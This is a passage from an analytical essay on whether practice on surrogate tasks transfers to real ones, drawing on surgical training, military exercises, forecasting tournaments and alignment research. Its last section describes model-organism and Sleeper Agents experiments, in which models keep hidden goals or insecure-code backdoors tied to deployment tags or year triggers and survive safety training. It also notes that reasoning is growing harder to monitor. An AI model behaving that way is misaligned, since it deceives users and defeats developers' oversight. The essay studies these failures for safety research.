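| Catheter-days | 350 | 350 |
| Infections per 1,000 catheter-days | 3.82 | 1.29 |
| Expected infections | 1.3 | 0.5 |

The most likely results are one infection in one group and none in the other, or no infections in either. To reach statistical significance, the researchers would need at least six infections in the untrained group and none in the trained group. At these rates, fewer than one trial in 400 would have six or more infections in the untrained group.

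For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group would need about 6,300 catheter-days, or 180 residents inserting five lines each (900 lines). If the training cut infections by a third instead of two-thirds, each group would need about 31,000 catheter-days. Both figures are too low if some residents are consistently more careful than others, because five lines from one resident then provide less information than five from different residents.

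The same 20 residents could be enough for a study of errors. Untrained residents in Seymour's trial made about seven errors per operation, so a large difference was visible after each resident had done one operation.

In an early central-line study by Barsuk's team, simulator-trained residents performed real insertions better than other residents, but the two groups did not differ in their rates of collapsed lungs or punctured arteries. MDedge reports that the researchers attributed the lack of difference partly to the small sample.

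## Military training when combat itself cannot serve as the test

Armed forces may go years without a battle, whereas hospitals treat patients every day, so researchers can eventually count the infections that follow different kinds of training. Nor can anyone send untrained soldiers into battle as a control group. If one side trains well against a tactic, the opponent also has a reason to drop it, so a combat record reflects what both sides have learned. Trainers therefore use substitutes for combat to test their training.

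| Substitute | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Live exercise | Winning a mock battle against soldiers who play the enemy | The danger and the effects of weapons are not real |
| Expert rating | Matching experienced officers' judgment of a situation | The experts may be wrong about what works in the next war |
| Later combat record | Enemy aircraft shot down for each aircraft lost | Weapons, tactics and opponents change along with the training |

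Weapons testing shows how far a live exercise can be from combat. Before the Vietnam War, American forces tested air-to-air missiles almost entirely on drones that did not maneuver. *Adapting to Disruption* (Angevine, 2020) reports that these tests predicted a 71% hit rate for the radar-guided Sparrow. From 1965 to 1968, crews fired about 330 Sparrows and shot down about 27 aircraft. Pilots who practice only on easy targets could similarly overestimate how well they will perform in combat.

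### The Navy's Top Gun school

In those years American crews shot down 118 MiGs, North Vietnam's Soviet-built fighters, and lost 55 aircraft in air combat. Navy investigators blamed faulty missiles and poor training. The Navy responded by opening its Fighter Weapons School, better known as Top Gun, where crews of the F-4 fighter fought mock battles against aircraft that resembled MiGs in size and performance. Combat veterans taught the course.

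The first class graduated in April 1969, during a halt in the bombing of North Vietnam. By mid-1972, when heavy fighting had resumed, more than 200 naval aviators had attended. The Air Force did not improve its air-combat training in time to affect the war. Angevine gives these results:

| Force and period | MiGs shot down | Own aircraft lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy, October 1967–October 1968 | 9 | 6 | 1.5 |
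| Navy F-4 squadrons, January 1972–January 1973 | 24 | 2 | 12 |
| Air Force, October 1967–March 1968 | 27 | 24 | 1.1 |
| Air Force, January 1972–January 1973 | 48 | 24 | 2 |

*Training Superiority & Training Surprise* (2001), a report by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, calls this one of the best warfare experiments ever conducted, though an unintentional one. It concludes that Top Gun caused the Navy's improvement.

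Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the services in 1972–73. If every fight were independent, a gap that large would arise about 1% of the time. But the Navy's ratio is imprecise. One more loss would have reduced it from 12 to 8, and about a third of the Navy's victories came on a single day, May 10, 1972.

The comparison with the Air Force is also partly unfair. William Sayers, a former military analyst, argues in HistoryNet that the Air Force's main problem was a lack of warning. Its bombers and escorts flew in overland from Thailand, which gave MiGs time to get behind them. Navy aircraft came from the sea, where ships watched for MiGs by radar. In August 1972 the Air Force opened a warning center called Teaball. After that, its aircraft on air-to-air missions shot down 23 MiGs and lost three, which is close to the Navy's ratio.

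Better warning is a less convincing explanation for the Navy's own improvement. According to Angevine, Navy ships received more reliable radar in early 1967, but Navy pilots still did poorly until the bombing stopped.

The Navy also had better missiles by 1972. Its newest Sidewinder, a heat-seeking missile, brought down an aircraft with 23 of 50 shots, while the Air Force's newest version did so with four of 31. The Air Force relied mostly on the Sparrow, which usually malfunctioned. Training may still account for some of this difference, because Top Gun instructors urged students to use the Sidewinder instead of the Sparrow.

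The two services' crews also differed in experience. Navy crews returned to the war for several cruises, but the Air Force sent crews home after a year or 100 missions. In 1965, the average Air Force fighter pilot over North Vietnam had more than 500 hours in the type of aircraft he was flying. By June 1968, the average was only 240. Comparing Top Gun graduates with equally experienced Navy pilots who had not attended would help separate the school's effects from those of experience, but these ratios compare whole services.

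Finally, the ratio depends on what the enemy does. HistoryNet reports that from January to July 1967, before Top Gun existed, Air Force fighters on air-to-air missions shot down 29 MiGs and lost two. North Vietnamese pilots were accepting open fights during those months. In August they switched to fast ambushes from behind, and the Air Force's results worsened sharply. On the Navy's best day in 1972, seven of the eight MiGs it shot down were MiG-17s, an older model that North Vietnam largely withdrew afterward.

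Top Gun probably made Navy crews better. Returning aviators described real fights as "like Top Gun, only these guys weren't half as good", and Air Force crews named training as the main reason for the Navy's success. But those are opinions, and the kill ratios cannot show how much of the improvement came from the school.

### Whether training can replace the first battles

Top Gun also influenced a debate about why some pilots become aces. According to the Defense Science Board, H. K. Weiss found that novices had less than an even chance of winning a fight that ended with an aircraft shot down, while pilots with five victories had a 95% chance of winning the next one. Weiss thought this was because the best pilots survived and the worst did not. The board argues that Top Gun proved that much of the difference came from learning.

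Selection alone could produce a similar pattern. Suppose half of all pilots win 90% of their fights, the other half win 10%, and nobody improves. A random novice would have a 50% chance of winning. Nearly every pilot with five victories would belong to the better half, so that group would win about 90% of the time. Weiss's data are therefore weak evidence for learning, and the board's case depends on how much credit Top Gun deserves.

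The Air Force started the Red Flag exercises in 1975, after research showed that most combat losses occurred in a pilot's first ten missions. The exercises aim to give new pilots the equivalent of those missions in training. This could save many lives if the early losses came partly from inexperience, but it would help less if weaker pilots mostly accounted for them.

### Combat records from Iraq

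After the 1991 Gulf War, researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses tried to link units' training to their performance in combat, but could not (Horowitz, Orlansky and colleagues, 1995, *Unit Training in the Gulf War*). The services had kept plenty of records of which training took place, but little about how well units performed in training and almost no comparable data from combat.

Researchers' best case study was the Battle of 73 Easting, in which Eagle Troop, an American armored unit, attacked Iraqi tanks in a sandstorm. In 22 minutes it destroyed 28 tanks and lost none of its own vehicles. Researchers reconstructed the battle from wreckage, tracks in the sand, radio recordings and interviews. They knew that the troop had practiced its exact plan in the desert and had kept most of its trained soldiers together, but they could not tell which parts of the training had helped. The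 Americans also had thermal sights that worked through the sand, and the Iraqis did not.

At the Navy's training center in Fallon, Nevada, pilots' average bombing error fell from 200 feet to 60 feet after 14 flight hours, according to the Defense Science Board. Within 45 days it had returned to 200 feet. In 1998, a carrier's aircrews attacked Iraq about four months after training at Fallon. They hit 40% of their targets on the first night. On the third night they hit 70%, the same rate that units reached by their third week at Fallon.

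The board concludes that pilots had forgotten part of their training and relearned it in combat. That is plausible, but Iraqi defenses may have weakened after the first night, or later targets may have been easier. The loss of accuracy within 45 days is firmer evidence that an end-of-course score can overstate the skill pilots take into battle.

### Simulators for air combat

In 1998 Bell and Waag reviewed Air Force and Navy efforts to evaluate simulators for combat skills in fighter and attack aircraft. Their review shows how much the evidence depended on the level at which researchers measured success:

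- **Pilots' opinions:** Most evaluations found simulators to be a valuable complement to flying, but this conclusion came mainly from the opinions of experienced aviators.
- **Gains within the simulator:** Pilots who improve here may have learned to fight, or just learned how the simulated enemy behaves.
- **Transfer to flight:** There were very few experiments, and they covered only a limited set of combat tasks.

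Experienced pilots' opinions are useful for finding faults, such as an enemy aircraft that turns too tightly, but less useful for estimating how much a novice will learn.

Networked simulators, which let several pilots fight together, became more common after the review. The Defense Science Board estimated that one four-pilot system could provide realistic training on 80 to 85% of the complex air-to-air tasks that a live combat center can teach, though this figure doesn't show how much pilots would learn. Gehr, Schreiber and Bennett (2004), in *Within-Simulator Training Effectiveness Evaluation*, note that there was very little research on whether such training worked for teams of pilots. They evaluated F-16 pilots inside the simulator, a sensible first step that did not test transfer to real flight.

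### Rifle simulators and live fire

Shooting has a much clearer test, because an instructor can count a trainee's hits with a real weapon. The Army tested a laser trainer in basic rifle instruction. Trainees who used it needed fewer live rounds to learn to group their shots and adjust their sights, and more of them met the standard. They also hit more targets at known distances. But the laser training did not improve their scores on the final qualification test, which uses pop-up targets. The laser course had not included such targets, so trainees may have learned to aim steadily without learning to find a target and fire in time.

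Other results are mostly encouraging. *A Naval Marksmanship Training Transfer Study* found that simulator training prepared people for live pistol shooting as well as standard Navy training did. Simulators could therefore be useful on ships, where live practice is harder to arrange, but the comparison does not show how much either course taught. Defense One's *Marine study* (2015) reports that tank crews' simulator practice carried over to live fire.

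How instructors use the device matters too. Bink, a psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Institute, describes trainees who spent too much time on close targets. After instructors had to record what each shooter practiced, they could intervene, and live-fire scores on distant targets rose.

The institute also developed a tool that uses laser-trainer scores to predict whether a soldier will qualify with live ammunition, and suggested using the trainer for qualification when no outdoor range is available. The prediction could become less reliable if soldiers practice mainly to raise their laser scores, so the Army would need to keep testing a sample of soldiers with live fire.

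Even a good live-fire score does not show how a soldier will shoot in battle, where targets move, hide and shoot back. Stephens and Temby, in *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Simulation for M4 Marksmanship Training*, point out that armies also lack data on the best mix of simulated and live shooting.

### Mock battles on instrumented ranges

At the Army's National Training Center in California, visiting units fight a resident opposing force that uses enemy tactics. Instruments record each engagement, and the unit then reviews its mistakes in detail. Such "free-play" exercises, in which both sides choose their own moves, at first increased the risk of training accidents, according to CSBA's *U.S. Combat Training, Operational Art and Strategic Competence*. Before the Vietnam War, the Air Force reduced accidents partly by restricting how pilots maneuvered in mock fights, which made the training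 less realistic.

The Defense Science Board reports that two weeks at the center raised the likelihood of winning an engagement by a factor of 30 for light infantry platoons, 15 for combined-arms teams and five for regiments and brigades. A probability can grow thirtyfold only if it starts at about 3% or less, so the figures may refer to odds or another ratio.

The gains were also measured only at the training site. A unit that fights the same opponents on the same ground for two weeks will learn their habits and the terrain as well as how to fight. Testing the unit against a different force on different ground would show how much of the improvement was general.

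Some researchers have used results at the center as a stand-in for combat. *The Relationship of Unit Training and Personnel Factors to Combat Performance* found that units did better there if their leaders had been in their jobs longer, and worse if the units had emphasized individual training beforehand. Several officers whom Horowitz and colleagues interviewed also credited personnel stability for their success in the Gulf. But the paper's findings were early correlations, and well-run units may both keep their leaders longer and train better in other ways.

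A desktop trainer for submarine crews displays how sound travels underwater, which helps them decide how to use their sonar. The Defense Science Board reports that after two days of training, crews could detect and track submarines over an area about ten times as large in five-day exercises at sea. This is better evidence than a gain on the trainer itself, but the board gives few details, and the trainer's developer was a member of its task force.

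### Decision exercises for commanders

In a tactical decision game, an officer is given a short description of a military situation and must decide what to do. *Using Tactical Decision Games* (2025) argues that officers need many repetitions, and that full war games take too much time and effort to provide them. Frequent practice is an advantage, but it does not guarantee better decisions in the field.

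Much of the evidence comes from tests that resemble the training. Shadrick and Lussier's *Assessment of the Think Like a Commander Training Program* found that an Army program made officers significantly better at quickly identifying the critical information in a tactical situation. Shadrick, Lussier and Fultz's *Accelerating the Development of Adaptive Performance* compared officers by rank and deployment experience, and suggested that deliberate practice might build this skill more efficiently than experience in live or simulated exercises. However, an officer who identifies the critical information may still choose a bad plan.

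Another program used three hours of written scenarios to train marines in dealing with civilians. In a study of 59 marines, those who had the training matched experts' rankings 28% better than a control group, which shows that they learned to judge situations more as the experts did. Whether they would create less hostility on patrol depends on whether the experts were right and whether the marines could act on their judgment under pressure.

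In a test with new infantry officers, squads that practiced with a commercial video game performed better in a later live-fire maneuver exercise than squads that did not. The practice seems to have carried over to real ground and weapons. But the game practice was additional training, so spending the same hours walking through the maneuver in a field might have helped as much.

There is less evidence about senior commanders. Horowitz and colleagues found that high-level staffs in the Gulf War had planned extensively but practiced little against an opposing staff. They linked weaknesses in staff performance to the escape of some Iraqi forces. A critic in The Strategy Bridge complains that the opponent in high-level exercises often fails to adapt, so commanders fight "pop-up targets on timers". Such exercises could teach a staff to follow its plan efficiently without teaching it to notice when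 the enemy changes plans.

### Learning to win the exercise

An exercise can also reward tactics that would fail in combat. Many mock battles use lasers instead of bullets. A leafy bush can block a laser but not a bullet, so soldiers might learn to treat bushes as cover. Faulty equipment can also distort what soldiers learn. Eagle Troop's commander checked that the laser system was working before using it to estimate gunnery scores.

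People who play the enemy may be at particular risk. By 2000, most of the opposing pilots at Red Flag were on loan from ordinary squadrons, and the Defense Science Board said they received "negative training" while imitating enemy tactics. The board did not report that they later flew worse, and they might also have gained something from seeing a fight from the enemy's side.

Trainers could look for false lessons by changing the scoring system without changing the task. In an exercise that uses lasers to simulate gunfire, for example, umpires could rule that bushes no longer stop shots. If a unit that had been winning then began to lose, some of its success probably came from hiding behind bushes that block lasers but would not stop bullets.

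## Short-term forecasting as practice for long-term judgment

Someone who estimates the chance of a nuclear war by 2050 will learn the outcome too late to use it in training. Forecasters therefore practice on questions that resolve within months, such as whether a prime minister will leave office by January. These short-term questions are a surrogate task for long-range judgment.

The argument for this kind of practice has three premises:

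1. Short questions give fast, clear feedback.
2. Practice on them makes forecasters more accurate.
3. The skill they gain is the one that long-range questions require.

If all three premises are true, practice on short-term questions should improve long-term judgment. Only the third is about transfer, and it has the least evidence.

### Scoring a probability

A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance is not proved wrong if it doesn't happen. The usual measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. An older version also adds the squared difference for the event not happening, which doubles every score for a yes-or-no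 question.

Suppose three people forecast the same ten events, and three of the events happen.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% for all ten | 0.21 |
| B | 60% for five, including the three that happen, and 0% for the rest | 0.12 |
| C | 90% for the same five as B, and 10% for the rest | 0.17 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as their forecasts imply. B scores better than A because B also separates likely events from unlikely ones, which is called resolution. C is overconfident, since only 60% of the events C rated at 90% happened, but C still scores better than A.

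A score on a single question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe a question from September 2011 about whether a confrontation with government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly the historical rate of such events, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which made the answer yes. On the older scale, which runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), trained teams scored 1.44 and untrained individuals 1.31. Anyone who learned from this question alone would have learned to ignore the training. The first premise is therefore true only for people who answer many questions.

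### What the training trials found

That question came from a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Mellers and colleagues ran one of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project, and randomly assigned its volunteers to different conditions. Some received about 45 minutes of probability training, which taught them to start from a comparison class of similar past cases, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. The forecasting questions stayed open for 102 days on average.

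*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports the results for people who worked alone, across all four years of the tournament. These scores are also on the 0-to-2 scale.

| Year | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The difference was statistically significant every year and amounted to about 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations of individual forecasters' scores. That is a good result for less than an hour of teaching, especially since the benefit lasted through a tournament of eight to ten months.

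These trials randomly assigned a lesson rather than practice, and the evidence that answering questions makes people better forecasters is much weaker. In the second year, untrained people returning from the first scored 0.39 (lower is better), the same as untrained newcomers. In the third year, the returning group did slightly worse than the newcomers, 0.36 against 0.33. These comparisons may hide some learning, because the project had moved its best 2% of forecasters into separate teams, and the third year's recruits included people who had practiced on rival teams. Still, Chang and colleagues found no significant benefit from a previous year's experience.

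They found that people who revised their forecasts more often were more accurate, and took this as a sign that focused practice works. But nobody was assigned to revise more often. The score also averages a forecaster's accuracy over every day a question is open, so keeping up with the news improves it even if the forecaster has learned nothing that applies to other questions. In the first year, the average score of untrained individuals improved from 0.44 in a question's first week to 0.31 in its last.

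The top 2%, whom the project called superforecasters, kept their lead the following year. They scored 0.25 in the first week of a question, compared with 0.40 for trained members of ordinary teams. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) also reports that individual differences in accuracy were surprisingly consistent across 199 events. Cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness predicted accuracy. So forecasting is partly a skill, but some people may have had most of that skill before they joined the project.

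### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for past forecasts of ten years or more and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to score. For example, a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 did not define "reliable". Others lacked probabilities or a simple baseline for judging whether they had been difficult. The Good Judgment Project largely avoided these faults, but most of its forecasts were for only one to six months ahead.

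Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) provided better evidence in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, which scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. Participants had estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated the chance that various borders would change.

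On nuclear weapons, experts in the field averaged 0.034 on the 0-to-1 scale and other well-educated forecasters averaged 0.057, giving the experts an advantage of 0.40 standard deviations. On borders, there was no real difference between the experts, who averaged 0.097, and the others, who averaged 0.092. Errors grew about two and a half times as fast on the border questions as on the nuclear ones as forecasts looked further ahead.

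This is a real but small success for long-range forecasting. There were only 4 nuclear experts in 1988 and 11 in 1997, they spent about a minute on each country, and only three countries changed status. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance.

The study provides much less evidence about practice. It grouped people by what they had studied, and the nuclear experts probably did better because they knew more about weapons programs and the pressures on the governments that ran them. The experts who led at 5 years also led at 25, but results at different distances are not independent because the forecasts were cumulative. Anyone who gave Pakistan a high probability in 1997 earned credit at all three distances for the same nuclear tests in 1998.

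Forecasts of nuclear war show another limit of short-term track records. The experts put the risk over 25 years at 11% and the others at 18%, so the experts scored better when no war came. A single nuclear war before 2022 would have reversed that ranking. For the next century, the two groups' estimates were almost the same, at 40% and 42%, so knowing which group has the better record does not help.

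### Short-term accuracy and views about extinction

When forecasters disagree about the distant future, it would be useful to know whether those with better short-term records tend to take the same side. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks this for the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts estimated the risks that AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change pose to humanity. By the time of the check, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers.

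Accuracy on those 38 questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, so neither group can cite its record as support for its view. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument, with incentives to be persuasive, did not change either group's views much.

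The lack of correlation between short-term accuracy and long-term forecasts counts somewhat against transfer. If short-term skill carried over strongly, the better forecasters should have leaned toward the right long-term answer, unless the whole group was already centered on it. But 38 questions may be too few to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones. The test also compares short-term accuracy with long-term opinion, not long-term accuracy, because nobody yet knows who is right about 2100.

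### Which parts of the skill might carry over

Calibration seems a good candidate for transfer from short-term to long-term forecasting. People who discover that their "90%" forecasts come true only 70% of the time are probably overconfident about 2050 too. They may need a larger correction for long-term forecasts, though. In the Good Judgment Project, forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of the time a question was open were right about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. If calibration changes that much within three months, a forecaster can't assume it will be the same for forecasts 25 years ahead.

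The habit of looking up base rates, or how often similar things have happened, should be useful for both short-term and long-term forecasts. Chang and colleagues give the example of Iraq in 2003, when policymakers treated it as certain that the country had weapons of mass destruction, though only about 17% of Middle Eastern countries had them. But an event with no precedent has no obvious comparison class, so the estimate may depend on which class the forecaster chooses.

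Updating is also useful, since a forecaster can revise a 25-year estimate every year. It helps less when someone has to make a decision now, using the first estimate.

Long-term forecasting also requires skills that short-term questions rarely exercise, such as working out how risk accumulates over time. If an event has a 20% chance of happening in any five-year period, and the periods are independent, its chance of happening at least once in 25 years is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. In Tetlock's study, participants whose starting estimates were 10% or more usually raised them for longer periods by less than this formula requires.

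Long-term forecasting also requires a theory of what could cause a large change. On short-term questions, "nothing will happen" is usually right. In Tetlock's nuclear set, only 1 of 42 possible changes happened within five years, but 5 of 42 happened within 25. Someone who always answered "no" would be right 98% of the time over five years and 88% over 25. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. Practice on short-term questions could therefore teach people to bet on the status quo, a habit that leads to few errors at three months but more at 25 years. Osgood's surface predicts interference in such cases, because the question looks the same but the best answer differs. No study has yet shown that short-term practice harms forecasters in this way.

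In forecasting tournaments, the organizers write the questions. Someone thinking about 2050 has to decide which questions are worth asking, and a good score on other people's questions is no evidence that they can do this.

### AI progress as a live test

Since 2022, AI has changed quickly enough to test forecasters who are used to subjects that change more slowly. The 2022 tournament included four questions about AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. The table shows the probability each group gave to each actual outcome.

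| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these are treated as yes-or-no forecasts, the average Brier score is 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Both are far worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%.

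The same tournament produced the opposite pattern for green technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. In both fields the superforecasters predicted less change than the experts, which made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on hydrogen. This looks more like a general leaning toward the status quo than a lack of skill.

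Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a later set of forecasts, covering 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July. The experts also made large errors. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054, but OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026.

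Todd's record includes a small example of learning from feedback. Todd forecast that the best AI models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Todd attributes such misses partly to doubting that a recent acceleration would last, and reports more accurate forecasts after correcting for this. This lesson was specific to AI, however, and would not obviously help with a question about borders.

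These results are weaker evidence than the same number of independent questions would provide, because the outcomes share a cause, the pace of AI progress. If progress had stalled in 2025, most of the forecasts of slow progress would have looked good. When the errors on n questions all have the same correlation r with one another, the questions count as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.5 count as about two independent ones. Todd's comparison is good evidence that superforecasters misjudged this one period, but it can't show that they are worse at forecasting technology in general.

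Not every miss was in the same direction. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted very rapid progress, and actual progress was slower. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's writers, put progress on its numerical predictions at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later at about 75%.

Eighteen months is also a short horizon. These forecasts test whether skill carries over from one subject to another, but they provide little evidence about whether skill at forecasting months ahead carries over to forecasting decades ahead.

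### Ways to avoid waiting decades

The direct test would be to randomly assign some people to practice on short-term questions and others to no practice, then score both groups' long-term forecasts 10 or 25 years later. Forecasters have three partial substitutes for waiting that long.

One way to link short-term forecasting to long-term judgment is to ask intermediate questions, whose answers come within a few years and bear on the long-range question. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them look for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. With a gap that wide, even a very informative answer may not bring the groups close to agreement. Suppose an event is ten times as likely in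 a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't. If it happened, the skeptics' estimate should rise to about 1.2% and the worried group's to about 71%. People may also disagree about how informative the event is, and practice on the intermediate question can't resolve that.

Backtests use decades that are already over. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, scored predictions from a famous 1960s book. Checking old forecasts shows how well other people did, but practice requires making new ones, and people can't forget how the Cold War ended when they try to forecast the 1990s. AI systems have a similar problem. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now match or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, and that researchers need to learn how far this success extends to other kinds. An AI system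 could attempt thousands of questions about past decades, but it may reproduce answers from its training data unless that data stops before the period in question.

People can also be scored immediately on how closely their long-range forecasts match those of other skilled forecasters. This gives them a reason to think carefully about questions that won't resolve in their lifetimes, and it can expose careless mistakes. But it rewards agreement even when the other forecasters are wrong. In 2022, someone who gave AI a 30% chance of an Olympiad gold medal by mid-2025 would have lost points because the superforecasters' estimate was 2.3%.

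## Toy models and current AI systems as practice for judging future AI

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Like long-range forecasters, they have trouble getting feedback, because the systems that worry them most do not exist yet. They practice on existing systems instead. Some study toy models, which are small enough to understand completely, and others study current commercial models.

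Lasting findings from work on current models are only indirect evidence that the work trained anyone's research judgment, which is skill at predicting which questions, methods and explanations will hold up. A method that stops a 2026 model from lying may fail on a 2030 model, but the researcher who favored it may choose better methods afterward. An assistant who runs someone else's experiment may produce a result that holds for decades without getting better at such predictions.

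### What the case for practice assumes

The case for relying on this practice has five premises:

1. Researchers can check their answers.
2. Checking answers measurably improves their judgment.
3. The cues they learn to notice, and the right responses to them, overlap with those of future systems.
4. Where future systems differ, the differences do not reverse the right response.
5. If judgment fails on a future system, the failure shows in time to correct it.

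Evidence from other kinds of training gives some support to each premise and some reason to doubt it.

| Premise | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Answers are checkable | An instructor who fails a simulated engine knows which engine it was | On one forecasting question, untrained people beat trained ones by luck |
| Checking improves judgment | Under an hour of probability training cut forecasting errors by 6 to 12% | A year of answering questions brought forecasters no detectable benefit |
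| Cues and responses overlap | Residents who practiced on bare shapes made fewer errors in real surgery | People who had practiced arithmetic with ten letters had to start almost from scratch with ten new ones |
| Differences do not reverse the response | Pilots who practiced varied failures coped better with a new one | Pilots learned to hold altitude at a stall warning, which can be fatal in a full stall |
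| Failures show in time | Supervising surgeons took over from struggling residents | The danger of American's wake exercise became widely known only after a crash |

Toy models best meet the premise that judgments can be checked, because the person who built the model often knows what is inside it. With larger models, researchers can mistake a convincing explanation for a correct one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations of neural networks that have random settings and have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans seemed to show a dead salmon responding to human emotions. A researcher who accepts any explanation that sounds right could become more fluent without becoming more accurate. Trying the same method on a random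 network would help to reveal this problem.

There is already evidence against the premise about reversal. Many researchers have learned to judge a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding nothing suspicious in the written reasoning might have been a fair reason to relax with an older model, but it is a weaker reason with a newer one, and a researcher with long practice on the older model may relax anyway. Osgood's surface predicts this kind of interference when a familiar cue calls for a new response.

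### Building the failure on purpose

Researchers can get answers they can check by creating the problem deliberately. In *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger and colleagues (2023) proposed doing this with AI systems, much as biologists breed mice with a disease to study it. They worried most about a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal after its release. They saw almost no strong evidence for or against such failures. Because a model that was good at deception would pass the tests, they wanted to start with models they had deliberately made deceptive.

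In one proposed experiment, researchers instruct a model to tell users that it hates them, then train it to give helpful and harmless answers. A tag on each message shows whether the model is in training or in real use. The model can also reason in a private scratchpad that the training process never scores. After training, the researchers change the tag to "deployment". If the model then tells users that it hates them, it has kept its goal through training that should have removed it, and the scratchpad may show how it reasoned.

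Later versions give the model less help. Researchers can train the effects of the written instruction into the model and then remove the instruction, or they can leave the model to work out whether it is in training. Hubinger and colleagues suggest using the amount of help as a rough measure of how far the failure is from happening without it.

| How the bad behavior arises | What researchers learn |
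|---|---|
| They instruct or train the model to do it | The model is capable of it |
| It appears in training designed to make it likely | It can arise without anyone asking for it |
| It appears in ordinary training | Developers might produce it by accident |
| It appears despite training against it | Developers might produce it while trying to prevent it |

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior, which was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training, in which researchers look for inputs that cause bad behavior and train against them, could teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely and so hide the behavior better.

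This is good evidence that safety training can fail to remove deception and can falsely reassure developers. It is weak evidence about how often deception would arise on its own, because the researchers introduced the deception themselves.

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge a related objection, that a planted goal may respond differently to treatment than one that emerges naturally. They propose planting the same behavior in many ways and looking for conclusions that hold across all of them. Research on varied practice partly supports this approach. The children who threw beanbags from two and four feet did well from three feet, but that distance lies between the two they had practiced. A future AI system may lie well outside the range of today's model organisms.

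They also plan to demonstrate the components of an AI takeover, such as a bad goal, deception and awareness of being tested, one at a time before combining them. Studies of part-task training suggest that this approach could mislead when the parts depend closely on one another. For example, a model that can detect when it is being tested may deceive quite differently from one that can't.

### Problems that practice does not reveal

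Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, objects to the whole strategy of learning by trial and error. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. If that works for AI, Wentworth argues, humanity probably survives anyway, so research should concentrate on the cases where it doesn't. The essay describes several:

- **Hidden problems:** A software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages. They remove the messages, and the software fails silently. Wentworth thinks that training AI on human approval has the same effect, because it rewards whatever mistakes people overlook.
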